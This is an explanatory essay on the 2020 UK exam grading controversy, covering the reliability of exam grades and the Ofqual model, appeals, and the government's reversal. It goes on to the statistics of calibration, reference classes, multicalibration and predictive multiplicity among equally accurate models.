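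A fairer comparison would measure both the model and the exam against the definitive grade. If the model matches the exam 61% of the time, the exam matches the senior examiner 75% of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then both matches hold in 0.61 × 0.75, or 46%, of cases. Two errors will sometimes cancel out, so the model gives the definitive grade in roughly half of cases. This estimate is rough because students close to a boundary are at risk from both kinds of error. Still, it suggests that ordinary exams did clearly better than the model, though not nearly as well as most people assume.

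Comparing exam grades with the definitive grade also makes exams look more accurate than they are, because it detects only marking errors. A senior examiner can correct a harsh mark but can't know that the student had revised every topic except the one that came up.

### How much re-marking puts right

Ofqual has not accepted that a quarter of grades are wrong. Jo Saxton, then its chief regulator, told MPs in October 2022 that very few grades change when examiners review the marking, and called this "a key piece of evidence that exam grades are right". Sherwood (2022), in *HEPI Christmas Quiz*, used Ofqual's statistics to show that reviews changed 53,765 grades that summer, or 0.9% of nearly 6 million.

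That percentage includes all the grades nobody reviewed, so it doesn't show how often a review changes a grade. In 2024 schools challenged about 330,000 grades and almost 75,000 of them, or 23%, changed, according to figures that Sherwood published later. This rate can't be applied to all grades, because schools pick out results that surprise them or that fell just short of a boundary. But it doesn't support the idea that reviews rarely change a grade.

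Also, a grade that differs from the senior examiner's may never change. Boards accept requests for a review only from schools and colleges, as Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) explains, so a student has to persuade the school first. The reviewer then looks for marking errors to correct, and an examiner who was strict but reasonable may not have made any. Students whose grades are too high have no reason to complain. This shows in the 2019 results. Reviews raised the share of A*s by 1.1 percentage points in A-level English literature and by 1.6 in Latin, and the share of students reaching any particular grade fell in only four A-level subjects.

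If Sherwood is right that one grade in four is wrong, about 1.5 million grades were wrong in 2022, and perhaps half of those were too low. The 53,765 changes would then have corrected about one in fourteen of the grades that were too low. Nobody can give a firmer number because, as Sherwood (2026) complains in *How many exam grades include marking errors?*, Ofqual does not publish the proportion of grades that contain marking errors.

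The consequences are clearest in GCSE English, where a 4 is in effect the pass mark and students who get a 3 have to resit. The FE Week article concerns 120,026 candidates who received a 3. At a reliability of 61%, about 46,800 of them did not get the definitive grade. If the errors were evenly split, about 23,400 should have had a 2 and the same number should have passed. The Observer's *Nearly 40,000 pupils forced to resit GCSE English because of who marked* reports 2026 research with a higher figure, nearly 40,000 students who could have passed if senior examiners had awarded their grades.

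Both figures count only the students who lost out. Others will have passed because a lenient examiner marked their paper. These two groups partly cancel out, so the national pass rate can look normal. Fazackerley (2025) also reports, in *Novice examiners making GCSE English 'unfair', say teachers*, that some students went up by two or even three grades after a re-mark.

### Are an examiner's errors as arbitrary as the model's?

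Even if the two methods had been wrong equally often, their errors might not have been equally arbitrary. This is so even though both kinds of error would come from something other than the student's ability, either the severity of an examiner in an ordinary exam or the record of a school in 2020.

An examiner marks what the student wrote. A harsh examiner may take off a few marks, but better answers will normally still get a better mark. In 2020, better work could raise a student's grade only by moving the student above a classmate in the ranking.

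A teacher can also read the script, find an answer that deserved more marks and ask the board to look again. In 2020, according to *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, schools could appeal only if they believed there was an error in the allocation of grades or in the data. A brilliant student at a school that had never had an A* might have no such error to point to, because the grade could be wrong even when the school's past results were accurate, the teacher had ranked the student first and the boards had done the sums correctly.

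Re-marking reaches only one in fourteen of the students it might help. It isn't worth very much to the other thirteen, whose grades still depended on the examiner. But they could have found out by asking for a re-mark, and a school that suspects a whole class had a harsh examiner can ask about every paper. Neither was possible in 2020, because there were no exam papers to re-mark.

Examiners' errors are also less likely to affect all of a student's grades. A student taking three A-levels has different examiners in each, so one harsh examiner will usually affect only one grade. If each grade has a one-in-eight chance of being too low, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are too low is about 0.2%. The model's errors could be correlated, because it used the school's past results. At a school that had improved in every subject, a student could lose a grade in all three A-levels,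 and so could other students there.

Ofqual's other main defence was that the model's errors were unbiased, meaning that its grades were not systematically too high or too low. With teacher grades, it argued, students at generous schools would have gained at the expense of those at cautious ones. Avoiding this is a real advantage, but an unbiased set of grades can still contain any number of errors, because grades that are too high can offset grades that are too low.

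Errors that balance nationally can also be predictable at individual schools. When Ofqual tested the model on GCSE English language, schools' predicted results changed less between 2018 and 2019 than their real results did. A school with an unusually good year would therefore tend to get too few high grades, and one with a bad year too many. In A-level biology, the model was less accurate for schools whose earlier results were weaker. Ofqual said in its interim report that this did not put their students at a disadvantage, because the estimates were unbiased. The average grade at these schools may have been about right, but each student was more likely to get a wrong grade, and a classmate's overly high grade does not help a student who loses a university place because their own was too low.

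### Did some groups of students lose more than others?

Ofqual checked for bias between groups in two ways. It first used the 2019 test to see whether the model's grades were too high or too low for schools with many students from a particular group. Most effects were tiny. The largest was in GCSE history, where the model overestimated the share of students getting at least a 4 by 1.6 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of white students eligible for free school meals, a common measure of poverty.

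It then compared the calculated grades for 2020 with earlier years' results and found that changes for different groups were similar to those between 2018 and 2019. It concluded there was no evidence that the process had introduced bias.

After people asked about the gap between teacher grades and calculated grades, Ofqual's *Annex Q* split A-level students into three groups of roughly equal size by the deprivation of the area where they lived. These are the percentages for the most and least deprived groups:

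| | 2019 results | Teacher grades, 2020 | Calculated grades, 2020 | Reduction from teacher grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or above, most deprived | 20.0% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 10.4 points |
| A or above, least deprived | 27.6% | 39.7% | 28.3% | 11.4 points |
| C or above, most deprived | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% | 10.4 points |
| C or above, least deprived | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% | 8.3 points |

Compared with teacher grades, the model lowered results at grade C more for students in poor areas than for those in rich ones. Compared with the 2019 results, students in poor areas gained more, and the gap between the two groups narrowed from 7.7 points to 6.4. Which comparison is fairer depends on how accurate the teacher grades were. Ofqual warned against firm conclusions, because teachers tend to overestimate disadvantaged students' grades by more, and because students in richer areas already had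 high grades, which left less room for generous grading.

Ofqual's researchers later fitted the same statistical models to the 2020 teacher grades and to the exam results of 2018 and 2019, and looked for changes in how grades were related to a student's earlier results, background, school and subject. *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* reports that teacher grades were about half a grade higher on average than exam grades, but that these relationships were otherwise much the same, and it found no substantial bias.

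There were some small shifts. At A-level, boys had been doing slightly better than girls after accounting for other factors, and this lead shrank, possibly because teachers found it hard to allow for the last-minute effort they associate with boys. Grades rose slightly more for students at schools in the most deprived areas, at private schools and in small classes, and less for those at sixth-form colleges. They also tended to rise more in subjects with more coursework. Apart from students' earlier results, the characteristics of students and schools together explained less than 1% of the variation in A-level grades.

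This is good evidence that teachers did not favour one large group over another, but much weaker evidence that they gave each student the right grade. If a teacher mixed up two students of the same sex, background and earlier results, these patterns would not change. The researchers note that a substantial part of the variation in grades remained unexplained, and that they could not tell whether the unexplained part followed the same pattern as in earlier years.

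One of their findings does bear on individuals. Students' earlier exam results predicted teacher grades slightly better than they had predicted exam grades. Teachers may have removed some of the luck of exam day, which would make their grades fairer than an exam's in that respect. Or they may have relied too much on results from two years before and missed students who had since improved.

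## Why were the 2020 grades withdrawn?

Scotland published its results on 4 August 2020 and withdrew its adjustments a week later. England, Wales and Northern Ireland published A-level results on 13 August and withdrew their calculated grades on 17 August. Students instead received the grades their teachers had estimated, and those in England and Scotland kept any calculated grade that was higher.

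### Scotland

SQA had changed about 133,000 of the schools' grade estimates, a quarter of the total. Tes reported that 93.1% of the changes were reductions and that 96% were by a single grade. Critics focused on which pupils lost grades. According to Tes, moderation cut the pass rate at Higher by 15.2 percentage points among pupils from the most deprived areas and by 6.9 points among those from the least deprived. Tes also reported in *SQA was far more likely to downgrade state students* (2020) that state school students were almost twice as likely as private school students to lose a grade.

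The government defended the grades in *Question reference*, an exchange between McNeill and Swinney (2020), by saying that the gap in pass rates between the most and least disadvantaged pupils was narrower than in 2019. Both sides were right, because teachers in poor areas had estimated the largest improvements and SQA had cancelled most, but not all, of the improvement.

This was little comfort to a pupil who had gone from a pass to a fail. The government's *Equality impact assessment* acknowledges the narrower gap but says many young people believed that a statistical model, not their own ability, had decided their future. On 11 August the education secretary, Swinney, apologised to the 75,000 pupils whose results SQA had lowered (*Deputy First Minister*, 2020). He used his legal powers to make SQA issue the teachers' estimates, and Tes reported that he also promised enough university and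 college places that no one would be crowded out. The final pass rate at Higher was 89.3%, 14.5 points above 2019.

SQA did not accept that its method was at fault. It told an independent review that it had "no regret" about its approach to moderation, according to the Tes article *SQA results fiasco ‘could have been partially avoided’* (2020).

### What the government in England knew

Ofqual's first choice was to hold socially distanced exams, its second was to delay them, and its third was to calculate grades. At a House of Commons Education Committee hearing on 2 September 2020, Ofqual's Julie Swan recalled advising ministers in March that fair moderation would be "challenging, if not impossible" (transcript, *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services*, 2020). The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled exams anyway and told Ofqual to calculate grades.

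*Exam results 2020*, an internal government note Helen MacNamara (2020) wrote a week after the reversal, lists the warnings that followed. On 24 June Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools, complained that the model ignored teacher grades except in very small classes. Williamson met him on 15 July and then told Ofqual he was worried about how many grades the model would lower. On 31 July Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which runs an exam board, warned that the model would harm between 400 and 4,000 high-achieving students, depending on how one identified them. He suggested giving their names to universities. The government decided to leave the problem to appeals, which MacNamara calls a mistake.

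Williamson later said he realised the extent of the problem over the weekend after results day. But Schools Week's *DfE knew scale of result downgrades before 2020 exams fiasco* quotes an email of 5 August in which one of his officials asked Ofqual for reassurance about outliers. His department also had the A-level results, and the teacher grades to compare them with, four days before students did.

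### The grades people objected to

The process lowered 39% of teacher grades, but it affected a larger share of students because most take three A-levels. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* shows that about 184,000 of 275,000 A-level students, or two in three, had at least one of their grades lowered. Universities usually base offers on three grades, so a student could lose a place because of a single lowered grade.

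Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, used an example to explain to the MPs why so many people felt cheated. If 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A, they can all reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. In a normal year, 200 of them would do badly on exam day and get a B. The model in effect assigned those 200 Bs in advance.

This is the problem of the ten identical students on a larger scale. If nothing distinguishes the 1,000 students, 160 of the 200 Bs go to people who would have got an A. Good rankings would reduce that number, but no teacher can predict who will have a bad day in June. A student who gets a B in an exam at least had the chance to get an A. Taylor accepted that students in 2020 had not had "the appropriate degree of agency".

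High-achieving students at schools with weak records had a more specific complaint. Christian Wakeford, one of the MPs, described straight-A students who had received Ds or even Us and felt they had been given "someone else's D". Ofqual's Michelle Meadows had told the MPs earlier in the hearing that only about 0.2% of results, roughly 1,400 A-level grades, were potentially anomalous. Wakeford did not accept this, and the figure depends heavily on how an anomaly is defined. The process lowered about 25,000 teacher grades by two or more grades. Many of those teacher grades may have been too generous, but nobody could say how many. The 0.2% also leaves out the much more common case of a student who deserved an A and got a B, because such a result doesn't look odd.

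Ofqual considered correcting the outliers before results day. Taylor said Ofqual's legal advice was clear that extra rules for this would involve arbitrary judgments it could not justify. Ofqual therefore issued grades it suspected were wrong.

Some of the results were also hard to explain to anyone. MacNamara mentions a student with a D in mathematics and an A in further mathematics, the harder course. This could happen because small classes kept their teacher grades, and the same rule favoured private schools, which have more small classes. These are the percentages of A-level entries that received an A or above:

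| | 2019 | Calculated grades, 2020 | Final grades, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.3% | 48.7% | 60.4% |
| Academies | 23.1% | 25.4% | 35.9% |
| Sixth-form colleges | 21.9% | 22.0% | 31.5% |

About 8% of private school entries were in classes small enough to keep their teacher grades, compared with 0.6% at sixth-form colleges. Taylor told the MPs that standardisation had reduced the advantage of private schools, which is true compared with teacher grades. But newspapers and MPs compared the results with the previous year's, and by that measure private schools gained 5.4 points and sixth-form colleges almost nothing.

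### What a student could appeal against

The appeal rules gave students very little help. Taylor told the House of Commons Education Committee that a student could appeal directly only on grounds of bias or discrimination. A student who thought the model had produced the wrong grade had to ask the school to appeal. By results day, Ofqual's guidance allowed a school to argue that its 2020 class included an exceptional student, but the student still depended on the school to make that case.

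A student could not argue that their teacher had underestimated them. Taylor said that if a student claimed they would have got a B and the teacher said a C, there was no sensible way to hear the case, because no independent piece of work could settle it. If the school agreed that it had made a mistake, it could tell the exam board. The MP David Simmonds objected that this left schools to judge their own decisions, and that students whose schools refused to discuss the matter had no one else to appeal to.

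Ofqual had expected autumn exams to make up for this. Students unhappy with their grades could sit the papers and perhaps start university in January. But schools stayed shut for longer than Ofqual had hoped, and universities made no general arrangements for late entry. The A-level exams would run from 5 to 23 October, with results by Christmas, according to a letter in *John Dickens*, Schools Week's file of emails between Ofqual and the education department. Most courses would have begun long before the results came out.

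### The mock-exam appeals

After Scotland's reversal, Williamson offered students in England another way to improve their grades. On 12 August, the day before A-level results, the government announced that a student could appeal on the basis of a "valid" mock exam. Ofqual had warned Williamson that it could not be confident of allowing such appeals within its legal duties.

It was hard to decide which mock results counted as valid. Few students had sat every paper of a mock under exam conditions, and most had only tests taken at different times. Headteachers had also already considered the mocks when certifying each student's most likely grade, so appealing for a higher one would require them to contradict what they had certified. Ofqual decided to accept appeals based on mocks but not to let them raise anyone above the teacher grade.

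Ofqual published these conditions at about three o'clock on Saturday 15 August. According to Taylor, it had agreed them with Williamson's department and office. That evening, Williamson phoned the chief regulator and then Taylor to say that the conditions were not government policy. Ofqual's board met at around ten and took them down. According to Schools Week's *How exams survived one of their biggest tests*, Williamson was still insisting that day that there would be "no U-turn, no change".

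Taylor's account suggests that the mock appeals, more than any single fault in the model, forced the final decision. He expected the appeals to eventually give 85% to 90% of students their teacher grades. A small number without a suitable mock would have missed out, and others might have lost university places while they waited. Once the government had promised these appeals, it was simpler and fairer to give everyone their teacher grades. Ofqual decided to do so on Sunday evening and announced it on Monday.

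### The dispute with the Royal Statistical Society

Meanwhile, people argued over whether Ofqual had refused expert help. On 14 August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) wrote to the Office for Statistics Regulation, which later agreed to review the models. The Society said it had offered Ofqual the help of two distinguished statisticians with no ties to the exam boards. Ofqual would consider them only if they signed a confidentiality agreement. As the Society read it, the agreement would have stopped them from commenting on the choice of model for years.

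Ofqual (2020) replied on 21 August that this was wrong. It said the agreement protected only confidential information from the group's discussions, so that members could speak freely in them, and that members could still comment on the model once it was public. It also said it had answered the Society's concerns on 3 July, and asked the Society to correct the impression it had given.

On 24 August the Royal Statistical Society (2020) accepted that its members could have discussed anything Ofqual chose to publish. It said its objection was about the choice of model, including who had set the limit on grade inflation and whether that limit made sense. Ofqual had replied on 3 July, 51 days after the Society raised its questions, but the Society thought the reply had not answered them.

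Ofqual's *Non Disclosure Agreement* (2020) partly supports each side. It exempts information that becomes public, so a signatory could have criticised the published formula. But it covers technical, strategic and operational information "of whatever kind" that Ofqual supplied for the project, and it lasts for five years. For example, a statistician who learned in a meeting why Ofqual had treated rankings as exact could not have repeated the reason unless Ofqual published it. Signatories also needed permission to announce their involvement.

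It is less clear that the two statisticians would have changed the model. Ofqual already knew the Society's main objections, and Meadows told MPs that its ten external advisers included a member of the Society's education policy group. The secrecy probably did more harm by preventing a public argument about the method while there was still time to change it. Ofqual said it held back the formulas and the definition of a small class until results day because some students might otherwise have worked out their grades. That reason was weak in most cases, since a student would also have needed their rank, which schools were not allowed to reveal. The Society thought Ofqual could safely have published alternative models as soon as schools had sent in their grades.

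### Would a better model have survived?

Taylor told MPs it was "exactly the wrong conclusion" to think a better algorithm would have made the grades fair. He argued that the information was too poor and that the mistake was to believe the public would ever accept the results. Scotland's experience supports his view, because SQA started from teachers' estimates and still had to back down. MacNamara disagreed because she thought many of the model's faults were known and officials could have corrected them before results day, or moved it.

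The International Baccalaureate (IB), which runs a diploma that schools in many countries offer as an alternative to A-levels, also cancelled its exams, but it had more evidence about each student because its own examiners marked everyone's coursework. It combined those marks with teachers' predictions and an adjustment based on the school's record, including how earlier predictions had compared with final grades. Students still began protesting when the results came out in early July, and many of them blamed the school adjustment. On 17 August, the same day as England's reversal, the IB announced revised results that raised some grades and lowered none.

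Ireland had also planned to use schools' past results to adjust teachers' estimates for the Leaving Certificate, its main school-leaving exam. But Irish grades were not due until September, so the government could first see what happened in England. On 1 September it removed schools' past results from the model, though it kept other statistical adjustments. When the grades came out on 7 September, about 17% were lower than teachers had estimated, less than half the share in England. A few weeks later the government found errors in the code and raised grades for about 6,100 students, but it did not withdraw the results.

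This counts against Taylor's claim that no calculated grades could have been acceptable. It doesn't prove that removing school history made the difference, because Ireland also lowered far fewer grades and allowed results to rise. Students at strong schools also complained. One argued in the High Court that it was unfair to ignore his school's record, and the court rejected his case in 2021.

### What the reversal cost

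Under the higher-of-two rule, 97.8% of A-level entries in England received the teacher grade. The other 15,939 kept a higher grade from the model the government had abandoned. The share of entries with an A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, and the share with a B or above rose by 14.3. The number of students with three A-levels who got an A* in all of them rose from 3,007 to 7,754. GCSE results came out on 20 August under the same rule, and the share of grades at 4 or above rose by 8.9 points.

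Universities had already filled places using the calculated grades. UCAS, the admissions service, said that about 15,000 students who had missed out on their first-choice university now met its conditions, and most of them wanted places at the most selective universities. The government lifted a limit it had set on student numbers, but this didn't give universities more laboratory space or accommodation. Durham offered money and guaranteed accommodation to students who agreed to start a year later. Pearson, which awards vocational qualifications called BTECs, withheld results the day before they were due to raise them too.

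Exams did not return in 2021, and the government relied on teachers' grades with light checks. Schools Week reports that 44.3% of A-levels that year were graded A or above, compared with 25.2% in 2019. Ofqual then brought grades down in two steps, in 2022 and 2023, because its new chief regulator thought the public would not accept a sudden return to the old standard. According to Schools Week, grading has remained more generous than before the pandemic.

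### Was the reversal unfair to other students?

Simmonds told the committee that he was getting many more complaints about the reversal than about the original A-level results. Some came from students whose schools had graded cautiously. One teacher had told him of being instructed to submit only one A*, because the school had got one the year before, although three students deserved one. Swan said Ofqual's guidance contained no such rule. The guidance did suggest that schools check their grades against past results, and some schools evidently treated those results as a limit. Their students were now competing for university places with students from schools that had ignored the suggestion.

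These students were as badly placed as those the model had marked down. Their grades also depended on their school's record, though the school rather than Ofqual had applied it, and they still could not appeal against their teachers' judgment. Private schools' lead over sixth-form colleges in the share of grades at A or above also grew, from 21.4 percentage points in 2019 to 26.7 under the calculated grades and 28.9 under the final ones. Some of this increase is to be expected because more private school students are close to the top grades. At grade C, sixth-form colleges gained more than private schools.

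Candidates outside schools fared worst. The reversal did nothing for many of them, because adult learners and home-educated students often had no teacher who could give them a grade. Swan estimated that about 3,300 of these private candidates received an A-level grade, fewer than usual. Students who applied to university a year later also lost out, because some places had gone to people who had deferred.

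The withdrawn GCSE grades may even have been slightly more accurate than the final grades that replaced them. Each year a sample of students at about 300 schools takes the National Reference Test, a short test in English or mathematics. In its results analysis, Ofqual checked how often the 2020 test and GCSE grades put a student on the same side of a grade boundary. In English, at the boundary between a 3 and a 4, the withdrawn grades agreed with the test for 77.0% of students and the final grades for 75.7%, compared with 76.0% for exam grades in 2019. At the boundary between a 6 and a 7 in English, the withdrawn grades agreed with the test more often than the final grades did, by 2.5 percentage points. This was the only statistically significant difference between the two sets of grades.

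This is better evidence than the test on 2019 data, because it uses the rankings that teachers actually gave. But it covers two subjects taken by very large numbers of students, where a school's results are most stable, and it checks only one boundary at a time. We can learn little from it about A-level students in classes of 20, who were the ones protesting.

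## Why can data not fix one correct score for each person?

Roger Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each had an 80% chance of an A. Nobody can check that figure for any one student, because each student takes the exam once and either gets the A or doesn't. Statisticians can only check rates in groups. But every student belongs to many groups with different rates, and many different sets of individual scores can fit the same group rates.

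### What calibration requires

Let *Y* be 1 if a student gets an A and 0 if not, and let *f* be the score that a model gives the student. In symbols, calibration means that for every score *v* the model uses,

P(Y = 1 | f = v) = v

The statistician Philip Dawid proposed this test for forecasts in 1982, according to *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2023). A model that gives everyone the base rate (the overall share of As) passes easily because it uses only one score.

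Real models are never perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error is a common measure of how far off they are. It sorts scores into bands, compares the average score in each band with how often the outcome occurred, and averages the gaps. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) uses ten bands. The base-rate model would also do almost perfectly on this measure.

Squared error is harder to satisfy. It is the average of (*f* − *Y*)², and it splits into parts:

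E[(f − Y)²] = E[(f − m)²] + p(1 − p) − Var(m)

Here *p* is the overall share of As, and *m* is the actual share of As among students who got the same score. The calibration term, E[(f − m)²], is zero for a calibrated model. The term p(1 − p) depends only on the outcomes, so no model can change it. Var(m) measures how well the scores separate students who get As from those who don't, and better separation lowers the error.

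Take 200 students, of whom 60 get an A:

| Scores | Calibration part | Var(m) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100 students at 50%, of whom 50 get an A; 100 at 10%, of whom 10 do | 0 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| The same two groups, scored at 70% and 30% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| The 60 at 100%, the other 140 at 0% | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |

The model with scores of 70% and 30% has the same squared error as the base-rate model, but it is much easier to improve. Anyone with past results could relabel its 70% as 50% and its 30% as 10%. Relabelling can't improve the base-rate model, because that would require information about individual students.

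### The price of matching a distribution

Forcing results to match a target reduces accuracy even when the target is exactly right. Suppose students' true abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each student's mark *X* is their true ability *T* plus random error. The reliability *r* is the share of the variance in marks that comes from differences in true ability, so the marks have a variance of 1/*r*.

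*The Geometry of Informativeness* (Lee, 2026) shows that *r* is also the weight on the mark *X* in the estimate with the smallest squared error, *rX*. If *r* is 0.5, a student with a mark of 2 gets an estimate of 1, because on average half of such a lead is luck.

These estimates have an average squared error of 1 − *r*. Their variance is *r*² × 1/*r*, or *r*, so they vary less than the true abilities, whose variance is 1. Suppose 7.7% of students are good enough for an A*, the share who got one in 2019. When *r* is 0.5, only about 2% of students have an estimate that high. To award the usual number of A*s, an official has to spread the estimates out.

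The simplest way is to divide them by √*r*, which gives √*r* × *X*. The variance is now *r* × 1/*r* = 1, as it should be. The covariance of *T* and *X* is 1, so the squared error becomes

1 + 1 − 2√r = 2(1 − √r)

At *r* = 0.5, the error rises from 0.50 to 0.59, and no other way of matching the true distribution gives a smaller error. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir proved a general version of this in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021). They were studying image restoration, where the picture closest to the original on average tends to look less like a real photograph than a less accurate one. They showed that the smallest possible error when matching the true distribution is the best unconstrained error plus the squared distance between the distribution of the best estimates and the true one. For the students, that distance is 1 − √*r*, and (1 − *r*) +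 (1 − √*r*)² gives the same 2(1 − √*r*).

Drawing each student's result at random from the abilities consistent with the student's mark also matches the distribution, but this method is much worse because its error is exactly twice that of the best estimate.

| Reliability | Best estimate | Stretched to the true spread | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
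| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.40 |

Giving everyone the average would have an error of 1. So at a reliability of 0.25, results that look normal are no more accurate than giving everyone the average, and below 0.25 they are less accurate.

Stretching adds little error when the evidence is good. It multiplies the squared error by 2/(1 + √*r*), where √*r* is the correlation between the mark and the truth. Teachers' past predictions had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85, so stretching them would add 8% to 14% to the squared error. This suggests that a national target alone would not have done much damage in 2020. But the calculation assumes that the target is correct, and the model also set a target for each school, which was itself a prediction.

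Stretching never changes the order of students, but it only works if their estimates differ. Freirich and colleagues point out that when the evidence is the same in every case, no fixed rule can produce varied results, so varying them requires some randomness. That is why the official with ten identical students needed a coin. Scoring each student at 10% gives a total squared error of 0.9 (10 × 0.09), half the lottery's 1.8.

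Some tests deliberately use random draws. The International Computer and Information Literacy Study gives each student five "plausible values" for each skill, drawn from the range of abilities that fit the student's answers. *Beyond screen time* (2026) explains that these values are meant for estimating results for whole populations and are not precise individual scores. According to *Analytically Corrected Bayesian Modularization for Local Item Calibration* (2026), the correlation between a plausible value and true ability is the reliability, *r*, instead of the classical √*r*. At a reliability of 0.5, the correlation is therefore 0.50 instead of 0.71. The random draws do no harm in comparisons of countries, but they would be a very poor basis for individual students' certificates.

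### Right for the individual, the spread and the order

Exam grades also need to put students in the right order. *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models* (Shen and Louis, 1998) showed that no set of estimates can be best for individual values, the overall distribution and the ranking all at once. The best individual estimates can rank people badly when the evidence is better for some than for others. Suppose one student has a mark of 2 with a reliability of 0.4, and another has 1.5 with a reliability of 0.8. Their best estimates are 0.8 and 1.2, so the student with the lower mark ranks higher.

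Shen and Louis proposed a compromise called triple-goal estimates. A statistician first estimates the overall distribution, then estimates everyone's rank, and then assigns values from the distribution in rank order. Paddock, Ridgeway and colleagues (2006) argue in *Flexible Distributions for Triple-Goal Estimates in Two-Stage Hierarchical Models* that publishing a single estimate that does well on all three goals makes performance evaluations more credible.

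Lee tested the compromise in simulated trials that estimated a programme's effect at each of many sites. The best individual estimates had the lowest error for single sites in all 702 settings. Triple-goal estimates recovered the distribution of effects better in 688 settings, and estimates stretched to the right spread did so in 694.

Ofqual's procedure had the same outline, but it took most of the distribution from earlier students, whereas the triple-goal method draws on evidence about the people being judged for both the distribution and the ranks. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) warns that the triple-goal method relies heavily on the distribution the statistician assumes before seeing the evidence. At a school that had changed, the distribution Ofqual assumed was wrong from the start.

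### The reference class problem

So far we have assumed that each student has a chance of getting an A and that the only difficulty is estimating it. The usual estimate comes from a reference class, a group that includes the student and has a known record. A student with top-band GCSEs at the imaginary school in Ofqual's report belongs to two such groups, each with a correct figure. Nationally, 78.6% of top-band students got at least an A in the subject, but only 19.1% of past students at this school did.

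A rate based only on top-band students at this school may rest on just three people, in which case it has to be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Adding the student's sex, teacher or mock result shrinks the group further, until it contains only the student, who hasn't sat the exam yet. Roth and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Alan Hájek, call this the principal difficulty with getting individual chances from group rates. A statistician has to leave out some characteristics, and the data do not determine which ones.

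Dawid contrasts this approach with one that starts from individuals, where a model gives each person a score and its users then check whether the scores add up correctly in groups. Most machine learning works this way. Starting from individuals avoids having to choose a single group for each person, but it doesn't make the individual scores more certain.

Roth and colleagues illustrate this with rain. In one world, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In another, God chose half of all days at random before time began, and it is certain to rain on those days and stay dry on the rest. If forecasters know only the date, they cannot tell from any record of past weather which world they live in. Yet the true chance of rain tomorrow is 50% in one world and either 0% or 100% in the other. The same question applies to Taylor's students, whose results might have been a matter of chance until exam day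 or might already have depended on facts nobody had recorded.

### Multicalibration

If no single reference class is the right one, a model can at least be consistent with many of them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced this requirement as multicalibration. The designer chooses a collection of groups, which may overlap, and a small tolerance α. For every group *S* in the collection and every score *v*, the model should satisfy

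|P(Y = 1 | f = v, person in S) − v| ≤ α

The base-rate model fails this test if any group's rate differs from the overall rate. Multicalibration is also stricter than Ofqual's checks for bias, which compared average results between groups. It rules out a model that is right on average about students from poor areas but scores the strongest of them too high and the weakest too low.

Developers can make average scores accurate across many groups by correcting them repeatedly. They look for a group, or the people in it with a particular score, where the average score is wrong, and shift those people's scores by the size of the gap. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by the group's share of the population times the square of the gap. For example, correcting a gap of 10 points in a fifth of the population lowers it by 0.2 × 0.1², or 0.002. The error can't fall below zero, so the corrections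 eventually end. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proved that a suitable model exists for any collection of large groups and need be only slightly more complex than a description of the groups.

But the groups must be large. Suppose a country has equal numbers of city boys, city girls, rural boys and rural girls. The pass rate is 70% among city boys and rural girls, and 30% among rural boys and city girls. One model gives each student the rate for their type, and another gives everyone 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated among boys, girls, city students and rural students, because each of these groups has a pass rate of 50%. Yet the two models' scores differ by 20 percentage points for every student.

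Checking city boys separately would show that the model that gives everyone 50% is wrong for them. But a model that passes this check could still be wrong for smaller groups, defined by more facts about the students. Thirty-three yes-or-no facts allow 8.6 billion combinations, more than the number of people alive. A model calibrated for every combination would give the true individual chances, but Roth and colleagues note that learning it would take many observations of each combination.

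### Equally accurate models that disagree

As a result, equally accurate models can give the same person different results, which is called predictive multiplicity. Researchers measure it in several ways. Ambiguity is the share of people who get different results from at least two of the models. Pairwise agreement is the chance that two random models give a person the same result. Obscurity, which Cavus uses, is the share of the other models whose results differ from the best model's.

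These measures can give very different impressions. If nine out of ten models pass a student and one fails them, the student counts fully towards ambiguity, but pairwise agreement is 80%. If the best model is among the nine, obscurity is 11%. Adding models can't lower ambiguity, so a figure based on 50 models will tend to be higher than one based on five.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 models to classify medical images. The main experiment used 1,000 of them, 50 for each combination of five kinds of image and four model designs. The models in each combination differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. All but two of the 1,000 were statistically indistinguishable from the best model in their combination.

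The share of images whose diagnosis depended on the random numbers ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. The breast data had only 546 training images and 156 test images, so the 50% is about 78 images. With so few test images, models of one design differed in accuracy by up to 16 points without the difference being statistically significant. Lockfisch and colleagues also ran a more sensitive test that compares two models image by image. For one design on abdominal CT scans, this test found only 12% of the other models indistinguishable from the best on the test images, so some of the disagreement must have come from models that were less accurate.

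More accurate models disagreed less often. On breast ultrasound, a larger network raised accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and agreement hardly changed. All 50 models still gave the same wrong diagnosis on some images.

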